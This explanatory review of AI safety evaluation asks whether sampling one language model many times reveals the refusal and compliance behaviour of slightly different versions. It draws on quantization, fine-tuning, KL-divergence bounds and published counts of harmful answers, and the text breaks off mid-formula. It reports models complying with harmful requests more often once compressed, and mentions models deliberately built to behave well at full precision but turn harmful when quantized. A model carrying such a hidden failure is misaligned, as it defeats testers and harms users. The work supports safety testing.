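# Does sampling a language model's outputs reveal how a slightly different version would behave?

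## What is a model's behaviour distribution, and what counts as a nearby model?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece at random according to probabilities it computes. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and one way to learn how a model behaves is to run a prompt many times and count the answers. Another is to test slightly different versions of the model: a compressed copy, the same model on other hardware, a version that a customer has trained a little further, or one whose internal numbers a researcher has randomly changed. Testing these versions adds little if sampling one version many times already shows how the others would behave, but if it doesn't, a model can pass its safety tests while a slightly different version fails them.

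Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that anyone can download, gives a concrete case. Its developer released it with 16 bits for each internal number. Many people run such models as 4-bit copies, which fit on a laptop or a cheaper server. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, gave harmful requests to both kinds. The refusal rate was 62 percentage points lower in one 4-bit copy and 68 points lower in another, while a standard score of text quality went up by about 8 points in each. So the 16-bit version must have refused at least two thirds of the requests, and neither 4-bit copy can have refused more than about two fifths. A tester who looked only at the 16-bit version would have passed a model that many users never run. (4-bit copies in a different format moved refusal by less than 3 points on all six models tested, so the number of bits alone doesn't settle the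 matter.)

Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that a compressed model normally inherits the full-precision model's evaluation, and that people rarely recheck the compressed version. Kadadekar's experiment shows why that is risky. It does not show whether repeatedly sampling the 16-bit version would have revealed the same risk, because it used a single decoding setting and did not measure how often that version complies when a request is repeated.

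### How a model turns numbers into an answer

Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A checkpoint is one fixed, saved set of those weights. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the checkpoint computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With u(i) for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give is

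p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/T)

The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. A rollout is one complete sampled answer or agent run.

Suppose a user asks for help with a phishing email, and only two first tokens are at all likely to be sampled. "I", which opens a refusal, has a logit of 5, and "Sure", which opens compliance, has a logit of 3. At temperature 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the rest of each response continues as it began, the same unchanged model complies in about one rollout in eight and refuses in the others.

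The sampling settings affect these probabilities a good deal. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the logits, which lowers the probability of "Sure" to 2%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token (greedy decoding), so the user gets a refusal every time. Many hosts also limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to cut off the long tail of unlikely tokens, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and gives all the others a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.95, "I" reaches the 0.95 threshold by itself, so "Sure" can't occur at all.

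A model's behaviour distribution is the total probability of each kind of rollout on a prompt, such as refusal, partial help or compliance. It depends on the checkpoint, the prompt and the decoding setting. The compliance rate, which is the share of rollouts in which the model carries out a harmful request, matters most for safety.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) took 20 rollouts for each of 876 harmful prompts from four models of 7 to 12 billion weights. The 20 rollouts used five random seeds at each of four temperatures, so their counts blend four distributions. On one request for harmful instructions, 3 rollouts were refusals, 9 were partial answers and 8 (40%) were compliances, so a tester who sampled once could have reported any of the three. With the temperature held fixed, Llama 3.1 8B's responses received different labels across five seeds on 5.1% of prompts under greedy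 decoding and on 23.6% at temperature 1.

Greedy decoding discards most of the information about a model's behaviour distribution. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, point out that at temperature 0, with outside sources of randomness removed, a model's success rate on a question can only be 0 or 1. They typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures on coding, mathematics and reasoning questions. In a common pattern, the model always failed a question under greedy decoding but often solved it once the temperature rose slightly above zero. The questions tested ability rather than safety, but the same reasoning applies to harmful requests. A model that refuses a request under greedy decoding could comply almost never, or 40% of the time, when sampled at a temperature above zero.

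Those two cases differ in their margin, the gap in probability or logits between the model's first and second choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a change of a thousandth reverses the order, greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and everything after it may differ.

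A flip is a change of label on the same prompt between two versions of a model, such as from refusal to compliance. Sampling covers flips at tiny margins best, because a few draws from the original model at temperature 1 would have shown both continuations, although these flips look alarming in a greedy test. Sampling might miss flips where the original had a wide margin.

Totals can also hide flips. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports an experiment that compressed the working memory a model keeps of earlier tokens. Mistral-7B's refusal rate barely changed, from 63.1% with 16 bits to 61.9% with 4 bits. But 15.2% of the prompts it had refused at 16 bits flipped to compliance, so nearly as many must have flipped the other way. Those figures don't show how many labels would have changed on a second draw at 16 bits, so we can't tell from them how much of the turnover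 is due to compression.

### Four kinds of neighbour

A nearby model, or neighbour, is a version of the tested checkpoint with slightly different weights or arithmetic. Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of neighbour.

Quantization stores or computes with a model's numbers using fewer bits. There are several ways to round the numbers, and almost every weight changes slightly. Developers publish quantized copies, and users make their own. Hosts that rent out access to a model also have reasons to use quantized copies without saying so. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites the cost of serving large models and the pressure to answer quickly.

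Serving noise shifts a model's logits by tiny amounts, usually unintentionally, without changing the weights. It arises when the host's hardware, its software or the number of requests in a batch changes the order of the arithmetic, and so the rounding errors.

A light fine-tune is a short round of further training on a small set of examples that produces a new checkpoint. A customer may fine-tune a model to adapt it to a task. A provider may also do so, and Joshi and colleagues note that cloud providers can replace a model with a fine-tuned variant under the same name without telling anyone.

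Weight noise is random numbers that researchers add to a model's weights to see which behaviours survive a small disturbance and which new ones appear. Ordinary users don't normally use such a model. Researchers build other nearby models for similar purposes. For example, *Predicting rare LLM failures*, a post, uses a blend of two models to study failures too rare to count directly.

The boundary of "nearby" is loose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) includes edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places before the user's text, among the changes that can shift a service's output distribution. Such an edit changes the input but not the model, so it doesn't create a nearby model in the sense used here. Some compressed copies also behave very differently from the original. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to 2.27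 bits per weight. In 53% of its answers, it only repeated the opening of the article it was supposed to continue, which makes it hard to call this version a slight variation. Nearby models need testing because a small change to the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

People use these versions without knowing it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues compared the answers of commercial Llama services with those of the published weights and found that a third of the services deviated.

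### Why evaluations usually report on one version

In a safety evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of prompts or tasks, and a person or a second model labels each answer. The result is a rate, such as the share of harmful requests refused. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that existing work focuses on varying the prompts and takes only one or a few outputs for each.

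Developers test the final checkpoint because they are about to announce it, and they can't test fine-tunes that customers haven't made yet. Fixed settings make two models comparable. Testing more settings also quickly multiplies the number of responses needed. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) needed about 322,000 responses to cover nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, without covering fine-tunes or differences in hardware. The paper also notes that safety evaluations usually treat precision and temperature as fixed implementation details.

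The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises running several trials per item, recording the model version, provider and settings, and investigating large discrepancies with published scores. It also warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The guidance mostly concerns tests of ability and excludes refusal testing, but refusal tests run on the same servers, so the warning is relevant to them too. Following this advice helps readers identify which version a result describes, but not how the other versions behave.

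### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question of whether sampling one model "reveals" what a nearby model would do can mean three things, and the answer can depend on the meaning, even for the same pair of models.

Without truncation, and at any temperature above zero, sampling the original can in principle produce any answer the neighbour gives, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. With truncation, this may be impossible. In the phishing example, at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.95, the original's logits for "I" and "Sure" are 2 apart, and truncation removes "Sure", so no rollout from the original can open with it. If a neighbour's logits are only 1.4 apart, "Sure" has a probability of 5.7% and is kept, so about one in seventeen of the neighbour's rollouts opens with it.

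A model may be able to give an answer but do so too rarely for it to show up in a practical number of samples. If the original model complies once in a million rollouts and a nearby model complies half the time, a tester who takes 1,000 rollouts from the original has about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one compliance.

Samples from the original model can reveal a failure without showing how often the neighbour would produce it. Suppose the original complies in 5% of rollouts and the neighbour in 50%. A hundred samples from the original will almost certainly include a compliance, so the tester will learn that the failure exists but underestimate its frequency in the neighbour by a factor of ten. That difference may matter more than the discovery itself to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

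### Two expectations

One view is that a neighbour only reweights answers the original already gives. A slight change to the weights shifts the logits slightly, which multiplies each token's probability by a modest factor, so an answer that is common in the neighbour should at least be findable in the original. Ferrara's *QuantiBias* gives some direct support for this, though it tested stereotypes rather than harmful requests. With five sampled answers per prompt, quantized copies of Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 to 8.5 bits per weight changed whether any answer endorsed the stereotype on 9 to 13% of prompts. Ferrara found that resampling the same model would change the result on about as many. Angell and colleagues use the same idea in reverse. They sample from a version deliberately made unsafe and reweight its answers to estimate how often the original would give them. On most queries, an estimate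 from 1,000 of these samples matched one from 10,000 samples of the original. But they tuned the unsafe version to suit the original, which nobody does with a customer's fine-tune.

The other view is that a small change can make an answer that almost never appears common. If a nearby model makes each token of a harmful answer 10% more likely than the original does, a 100-token answer becomes almost 14,000 times as likely, because the increases multiply. People can also build such a case on purpose. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models that behave well at full precision but turn harmful when quantized.

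Both views can be true of the same model, because the first is mainly about what is possible and the second is about what a tester can find with limited resources. Which view applies in a given case depends on how often the original model gave the answer, and most comparisons of versions don't include that measurement.

Models differ widely in how much harmful behaviour repeated sampling reveals. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to Llama 3.2 1B, the model in the opening case. It gave a harmful answer to 16.6% of them under greedy decoding, and to 99.5% at least once in 10,000 draws at temperature 1. Kadadekar used different prompts and judges, but it seems likely that the 16-bit version already did much of what the 4-bit copies did, at some low rate. In the same test, Olmo-3-7B went only from 0.3% to 17.9%. The 10,000 draws found nothing harmful on the other 82% of queries, so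 if a nearby version of Olmo complied with those, sampling the original would have given no sign of it.

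## When must a nearby model's behaviour show up in samples from the original?

For most queries, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Olmo-3-7B and found no harmful answers. These samples limit how often Olmo itself can be giving harmful answers to those queries. They limit how often a slightly different Olmo would do so only if the two models' probabilities are very close.

### How many draws it takes to see a rare behaviour

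The softmax gives every text some probability, so a tester who sampled forever at a temperature above zero, without truncation, would eventually see every answer that any nearby model could give. On its own, this guarantee is nearly useless because it also covers gibberish. A 100-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 1% has a probability of 10^-200.

But any rollout that carries out the request counts as compliance, so a tester doesn't need to see one particular text. The compliance rate can be 5% even if no single compliant text is likely to appear twice.

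Let q be the rate of a behaviour in the original model. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − q)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for n gives about 3/q, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester therefore needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100 behaviour, and about 30,000 for a one-in-10,000 behaviour.

The same calculation works in reverse. If the behaviour appears in none of n draws, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. For each of Olmo's clean queries, that means below 3 in 10,000, though with more than 250 such queries, a few could still have higher rates. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still matter for a popular service. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and produces harmful output with a probability of one in a million, which is one harmful output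 a day on average. At 3 in 10,000, it would be 300 a day.

### Greedy decoding and top-p break the guarantee

With truncation, a text's probability is still the product of its tokens' probabilities, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out. If truncation excludes even one of those tokens, the whole text has probability zero.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that top-p sampling can remove tokens with a probability of up to 1 − p, so the excluded tokens aren't always rare. After "My name", for example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p of 0.95 removes every other token, including "was".

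In the phishing example, the two models' margins differed by 0.6 logits, but a much smaller difference is enough. At a top-p of 0.95, a model that starts a refusal with probability 95.1% and compliance with probability 4.9% never complies, while a neighbour at 94.9% and 5.1% complies in about one rollout in twenty. Their margins differ by only 0.04 logits. The 3/n rule still holds for the original as served with truncation, but it no longer indicates how the neighbour behaves.

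Other truncation rules have the same weakness. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes a truncating sampler as a rule that turns the probabilities at each step into a set of allowed tokens. A tiny change in those probabilities can therefore move a token in or out of the set. Under top-k sampling, for example, this happens when the tokens ranked k and k + 1 swap places.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case of truncation, since it excludes every token but the top one. A tester who wants to learn about nearby models from samples should therefore draw them without truncation, even if the product truncates, and test the product's settings separately.

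### How closeness between two models limits surprises

Now suppose the tester samples without truncation and a neighbour shows some behaviour at rate r. How far below r can q be?

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models are. Writing P′(y) for the probability that the neighbour gives text y and P(y) for the probability that the original does, it is

K = Σ P′(y) ln( P′(y) / P(y) )

where the sum runs over all texts. In other words, draw a rollout from the neighbour, work out how many times likelier it was there than in the original, take the logarithm, and average over many rollouts. K is zero if the models agree exactly, and the natural logarithm gives it the unit of nats.

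The link from K to behaviour is the data-processing inequality. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) puts it in plain words: transforming data can only make two probability distributions harder to tell apart. Labelling each rollout "complies" or "doesn't comply" is such a transformation, since it throws away the wording. The KL divergence between the two models' labels therefore can't exceed K. For a yes-or-no label, that divergence is

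d(r, q) = r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))

and so d(r, q) ≤ K. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove a slightly more general version, in which r and q can be the averages of any score between 0 and 1. So the inequality also covers a judge that gives graded harm scores.

If the neighbour complies half the time, r is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to −½ ln(4q(1 − q)) ≤ K, or

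4q(1 − q) ≥ exp(−2K)

The table shows the smallest q that the inequality allows in this case and for two rarer behaviours. The last column shows how many draws from the original are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once at that q.

| K per rollout | K per token, over 500 tokens | Neighbour's rate r | Smallest possible q | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 50% | 21% | 13 |
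| 2 | 0.004 | 50% | 0.46% | 650 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 50% | 1 × 10^-18 | 3 × 10^18 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 10% | 0.55% | 540 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 1% | 8 × 10^-12 | 400 billion |

At K = 0.2, a tester sampling the original can't miss a behaviour that the neighbour shows half the time. But if the neighbour shows a behaviour only once in 100 rollouts, the same K puts almost no limit on how rare it can be in the original, because K is the log ratio averaged over all the neighbour's rollouts. If 1% of those rollouts are a billion times likelier under the neighbour than under the original, their log ratio is about 21, and they add only 0.21 to the average. Safety testers mostly care about rare behaviours, so this second case should worry them.

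The bound also can't be tightened without more information. Suppose we raise the original's total probability of compliant rollouts from q to r, and keep the relative probabilities within the compliant and non-compliant groups the same. The resulting neighbour has a K of exactly d(r, q), so it meets the bound exactly. An ordinary quantized copy is probably nothing like this neighbour, but somebody building a model with a hidden failure would aim for something close to it.

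The smallest possible q in the row for K = 20 is probably too low. K for a whole rollout is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so it generally grows with length, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle*. A divergence of 0.04 nats per token, about the gap between a 50% and a 36% chance of picking one of two tokens, adds up to K = 20 over 500 tokens. Much of that total may reflect differences in wording that don't affect the label. If the first five tokens always settle whether the model complies, the tester can apply the inequality to those five alone. At 0.04 nats each, K is then 0.2, and the smallest possible q goes back up to 21%. This doesn't work when the model can start or stop complying late in an answer, or when an agent makes the important decision after many steps.

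Chen and colleagues found some experimental evidence that sequence-level KL exaggerates the problem. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task at several lengths and compared each model with the distribution that its training data came from. KL grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile, which is the share of texts from one distribution that are at least N times as likely there as in the other, didn't grow. The experiment didn't involve safety behaviour or compare two versions of a model, but the coverage profile applies directly to that comparison.

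They also prove that the share can't exceed K/(ln N − 1). With K = 0.2 and N = 1,000, at most 3.4% of a neighbour's rollouts can be a thousand times likelier under the neighbour than under the original. A behaviour that appears in 1% of the neighbour's rollouts could fall entirely within that 3.4%. Measuring the share directly could give a stronger guarantee. If the share were only 0.1%, at least nine tenths of the behaviour's rollouts would fall outside it, so the original would show the behaviour at a rate of at least 9 in a million.

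To estimate K or the coverage profile, a tester has to sample from the neighbour, and could label those rollouts directly instead of relying on the bounds. The bounds are therefore mainly useful for reasoning about neighbours that nobody has run, for example when a compression method has given a similar K on many other models.

Averaging the log ratio over the original's rollouts avoids sampling from the neighbour, but it gives the KL divergence in the other direction. A small value in that direction is a much weaker guarantee that the neighbour's behaviour will show up in the original's samples. At 0.7 nats, the neighbour could comply half the time while the original never complied, because texts that the original hardly ever writes contribute little to the average.

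Even when K is measured in the right direction, the number of samples needed can rise quickly with it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that if the log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities stays near its average, about exp(K) draws from one distribution are necessary and sufficient to estimate averages under the other. This is about 7 draws at K = 2 and 485 million at K = 20.

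### What a limit on every text would add

A limit on how much more likely the neighbour can make each text would be much stronger than a limit on the average. If the neighbour makes no text more than c times as likely as the original does, then adding up the compliant texts gives r ≤ cq, where r is the neighbour's probability of complying and q is the original's. So q is at least r/c, whether r is 50% or 1%.

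*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies this argument to copyright. It compares a model with a "safe" one trained without access to a given copyrighted work. If no text is more than 2^k times as likely under the model as under the safe one, the model is at most 2^k times as likely to reproduce the work. The paper proves a similar result for KL divergence, but only if the log ratio of the two models' probabilities stays close to its average except with some small probability. That small probability is added to the bound, so the bound doesn't limit behaviours rarer than that.

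Small logit shifts do limit the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same text. If no logit moves by more than s, a token's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2s), and the probability of a text of T tokens by at most exp(2sT). With s = 0.005 and 500 tokens, the factor is at most about 148. If the neighbour shows a behaviour 1% of the time, the original must show it with a probability of at least about 1 in 15,000, and a sample of about 44,000 rollouts would probably include it. With s = 0.05, the factor is about 5 × 10^21, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

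So the argument works only if the shifts are very small on every possible text. Vyas and colleagues can guarantee a limit because their algorithm builds the model to satisfy it. Nobody builds a 4-bit copy or a customer's fine-tune that way, and testing a sample of texts can't establish the largest shift over all possible texts.

K is defined for a particular prompt, but people usually want to quote an average over many prompts, which can hide a large difference on one of them. Suppose a neighbour matches the original exactly on 999 prompts in 1,000 and has a K of 20 on the last. Its average K is 0.02, which makes the two models look nearly identical. If the last prompt is a request for help with a weapon, the average hides the difference the tester was looking for.

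The average may not include any unusual prompts. A K measured on encyclopedia articles or everyday chat doesn't bound the K on harmful requests, and one measured on plainly worded harmful requests doesn't bound it on strangely worded ones. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They compared prompts within one model, so this isn't evidence about nearby models, but it does suggest that figures from one set of prompts don't transfer well to another.

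### Fresh noise and a shared shift

The discussion so far applies to any model with probabilities similar to the original's. In practice, nearby models come from changes to weights or arithmetic, and changing the weights doesn't affect outputs in the way sampling does.

The Gumbel-max trick samples a token without computing probabilities. It adds an independent random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), so each token is picked with exactly the same probability as in softmax sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the trick to separate a language model into a deterministic computation of the logits and random numbers that are independent for every token at every position.

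Because the random numbers are separate, researchers can store them and use them again. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise values that fit an existing piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the same noise on the new logits. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the models instead, including GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, and compared texts generated with the same noise before and after. Edits meant to alter how a model handled gender also changed completions that had nothing to do with gender. They didn't test refusals, but side effects of this sort are what one would worry about in a fine-tuned or edited model. (They also note that other sampling mechanisms could give the same probabilities and pair the texts differently, so a replay shows one reasonable answer to "what would this model have written?", not the only one.)

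A weight change, by contrast, happens once. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, the logits shift by roughly

J Δw

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of how fast each logit changes with each weight. J depends on the text so far, so some prompts see a large shift and others hardly any. But Δw is the same at every token, on every prompt and for every user, until someone replaces the model. In the simplified models that Chen and colleagues analyse, the logits are exactly linear in the weights and the formula is exact. In a real network it is an approximation, and it gets worse as the change gets bigger.

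Trying again therefore works well against unlucky sampling noise but poorly against a bad weight change. Reinforcement learning researchers have compared sampling noise and weight noise experimentally.

### A toy refusal

If the first token decides whether the model refuses a prompt, and refusal leads compliance by 5 logits, the original complies with probability 1/(1 + e^5), or 0.67%, so 1,000 samples will include about seven that comply.

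Suppose small weight changes move this margin, so that across neighbours it is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The standard deviation is invented, but a normal distribution is reasonable for independent noise on many weights, as long as the Jacobian approximation holds. Averaging 1/(1 + e^m) over the margins m gives an average compliance rate of 3.2% across neighbours, almost five times the original's.

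The average compliance rate rises even though margins are as likely to grow as to shrink. A neighbour with a margin of 7 complies 0.09% of the time, about half a percentage point less than the original, while one with a margin of 3 complies 4.7% of the time, four points more. About 8% of neighbours comply more than a tenth of the time. About 0.6% have a margin below zero and usually comply.

The tester with 1,000 draws from the original has found the failure, but can't tell from those draws that one neighbour in 160 fails most of the time. That proportion depends on the standard deviation of 2, which the original's answers don't reveal. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the original's samples would look the same, but practically no neighbour would fail even 2% of the time.

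The margin also determines how many draws it takes to see a compliance. By the 3/q rule, n draws will probably include one if the margin is below about ln(n/3). This limit is 5.8 logits for 1,000 draws and 8.1 for 10,000, and each further tenfold increase adds only 2.3. A weight change that moves the margin by 10 logits could make compliance common on a prompt where 10,000 draws from the original had included none. Experiments are needed to find out whether real neighbours move margins by a tenth of a logit or by ten.

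The gap is much wider when harm requires several decisions in a row. Suppose an agent causes harm only if it fails to refuse at three separate points, each with a margin of 5. The original model causes harm in about 3 runs in 10 million, so a tester would need about 10 million runs to have a good chance of seeing it once. If one weight change lowers all three margins to 1, each failure to refuse becomes about 40 times as likely, and the full sequence becomes about 65,000 times as likely, occurring in 1.9% of runs. The increase compounds because the weight change makes failure more likely at all three points, whereas sampling noise is independent at each. This suggests that sampling the original reveals less about nearby models in long agent tasks than in single answers, though a real weight change might lower one margin and raise another.

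### Variation within a model and between models

Someone who picks a neighbour at random and draws one rollout from it faces both sources of randomness at once. The law of total variance separates them. Let Y be 1 if the rollout complies and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the compliance rate of the neighbour that produced it. Then

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where E is the average over neighbours. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the split in this form for yes-or-no labels. E[p(1 − p)] is the within-model part, the average variance among one neighbour's own rollouts. Var(p) is the between-model part, which measures how much the compliance rates themselves differ.

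Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, splits in a similar way:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | model)] + I(Y; model)

Here the within-model part is the average entropy of a single model's labels. The between-model part is the mutual information, or how much less uncertain the label becomes once we know which model produced it. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives both splits for neural networks whose weights are uncertain. The paper averages over weights that are plausible given the training data, but the algebra is the same for any collection of neighbours.

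In the toy case, the total variance is 0.0312, of which 81% is within models and 19% is between them. The total entropy is 0.142 nats, of which 31% is between models. Resampling the original estimates its own p(1 − p), which is 0.0066. This is a poor estimate of the average within-model variance, 0.0253, because many neighbours comply more often than the original. Drawing more samples from the original makes the estimate of 0.0066 more precise but provides no information about the between-model variance, Var(p). Estimating Var(p) requires several models and at least two rollouts from each, because a single rollout can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that happened to comply once.

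When labels have more than two values, the between-model variance can be zero even if the models behave differently. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out more generally that variance depends only on second moments, while the entropy split captures other differences between distributions. For example, suppose a refusal scores 0, partial help 1 and compliance 2. One neighbour always gives partial help, and another refuses half the time and complies half the time. Both average 1, so the between-model variance is zero. But a single label is enough to identify which model produced it, so the mutual information is as high as it can be for two equally likely models.

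The between-model part also depends on which neighbours the tester chooses. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) trained five small add-ons (adapters) on one frozen copy of Qwen3-8B and used their disagreement to direct a search for new mathematical constructions. They argue that they need several sets of weights because one network's entropy can't separate gaps in what it has learned from real ambiguity. In pilot runs without a term to keep the adapters different, they became nearly identical within two or three passes of training, and the disagreement score fell below 0.001. A safety tester who checked five neighbours that similar would find almost no between-model variation and might wrongly conclude that all nearby models behave alike.

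Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measured both kinds of variation on the same questions. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds and took one greedy answer from each. They also sampled several answers from one model. Then they checked how well disagreement within each set predicted wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions, disagreement among the samples scored 0.73 and disagreement among the copies 0.50. On grade-school mathematics, the samples scored 0.53 and the copies 0.60. So the two measured different things, at least for this model, although the mathematics scores are weak and five answers give only a rough estimate of disagreement. The experiment didn't test whether the samples contained the answers that the copies gave, which a safety tester would need to know.

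## How much misbehaviour does repeated sampling of one model uncover?

The best evidence for relying on samples from one model comes from the experiment by Angell and colleagues on Llama 3.2 1B, Olmo-3-7B and three other small open models. The researchers gave the models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without using jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help someone with bad intentions, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, first under greedy decoding and then in 10,000 draws at temperature 1.

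| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 5 of the requests under greedy decoding and with about 230 when sampled repeatedly. If a slightly different version of the model complied with any of those 230, a tester who had seen the samples would have had some warning.

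The number of draws also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With 100 draws per request on a subset of 100 requests, Llama gave a harmful answer to 11% of them and Qwen to 17%. Llama's share passed Qwen's after about 1,000 draws and was ten points higher at 10,000, so which model is safer depends on how many times people will ask. Qwen seems to have more requests that it answers harmfully once in a few hundred tries, and Llama more that it answers harmfully once in several thousand.

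### Averages settle before the list of failing prompts does

Few testers can collect three million answers per model, but estimating an average failure rate takes far fewer. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety test 5 times each, and then 150 times each. Qwen 2.5 7B's share of unsafe answers went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five runs per prompt can therefore give an accurate failure rate but miss half or more of the prompts on which a model fails, and a tester needs the list of those prompts to guess where a slightly different version might fail.

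Prompts that resemble known failures tend to fail too, so sampling every prompt many times is wasteful. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple predictor on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five draws, then used it to rank the prompts that had shown no failures. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth.

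Larsen took 20 rollouts per prompt from each of the four models, using 491 prompts from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one of the three labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single rollout matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases, and the majority of three rollouts matched it in 95.1%. Larsen recommends at least three rollouts per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

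That advice suits someone who wants to know a model's usual answer, but a safety tester needs to know whether the model ever complies. If a model refuses a prompt 18 times and complies twice, the majority label is reliably "refusal", which hides the two compliances. Much of the instability was also mild. Llama's labels changed on 24.9% of prompts, but on only 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal.

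Larsen estimates that requests which produced any compliance took a median of two tries. But if a request gets compliance once in 100 tries, twenty rollouts will miss it about four times in five, so this median mostly describes requests that get compliance often. Nearly all the requests that needed thousands of samples in Angell and colleagues' experiment would have looked like firm refusals in Larsen's.

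Joshi and colleagues argue that safety tests using greedy decoding make models look more robust than they are. In their figures, Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful answer to 6% of attack prompts under greedy decoding, and gives at least one harmful answer in eight samples to 32%. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the numbers are 3% and 28%. The caption mentions "our simulations", so it's unclear how much of this the researchers measured. Angell and colleagues' counts are much better evidence for the same point.

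Joshi and colleagues also claim that the illusion grows as models get more capable. They base this on an index that measures the share of the eight-sample risk that greedy decoding misses. The index rises from 20% for Phi-2, an old and small model, to 89% for the DeepSeek model, but the eight-sample risk falls from 75% to 28% between the two. Among the five models with the lowest greedy risk, the gap between eight-sample and greedy risk stays at 25 to 27 points, so the index rises there because the greedy risk falls. These figures don't show that better models have more hidden risk in absolute terms.

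### Forecasting the worst query

Deeper sampling helps only with the requests on the tester's list, and users will send many others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of those will be. They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If p is the highest such probability among n queries, they find that

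−ln p ≈ C n^(−k)

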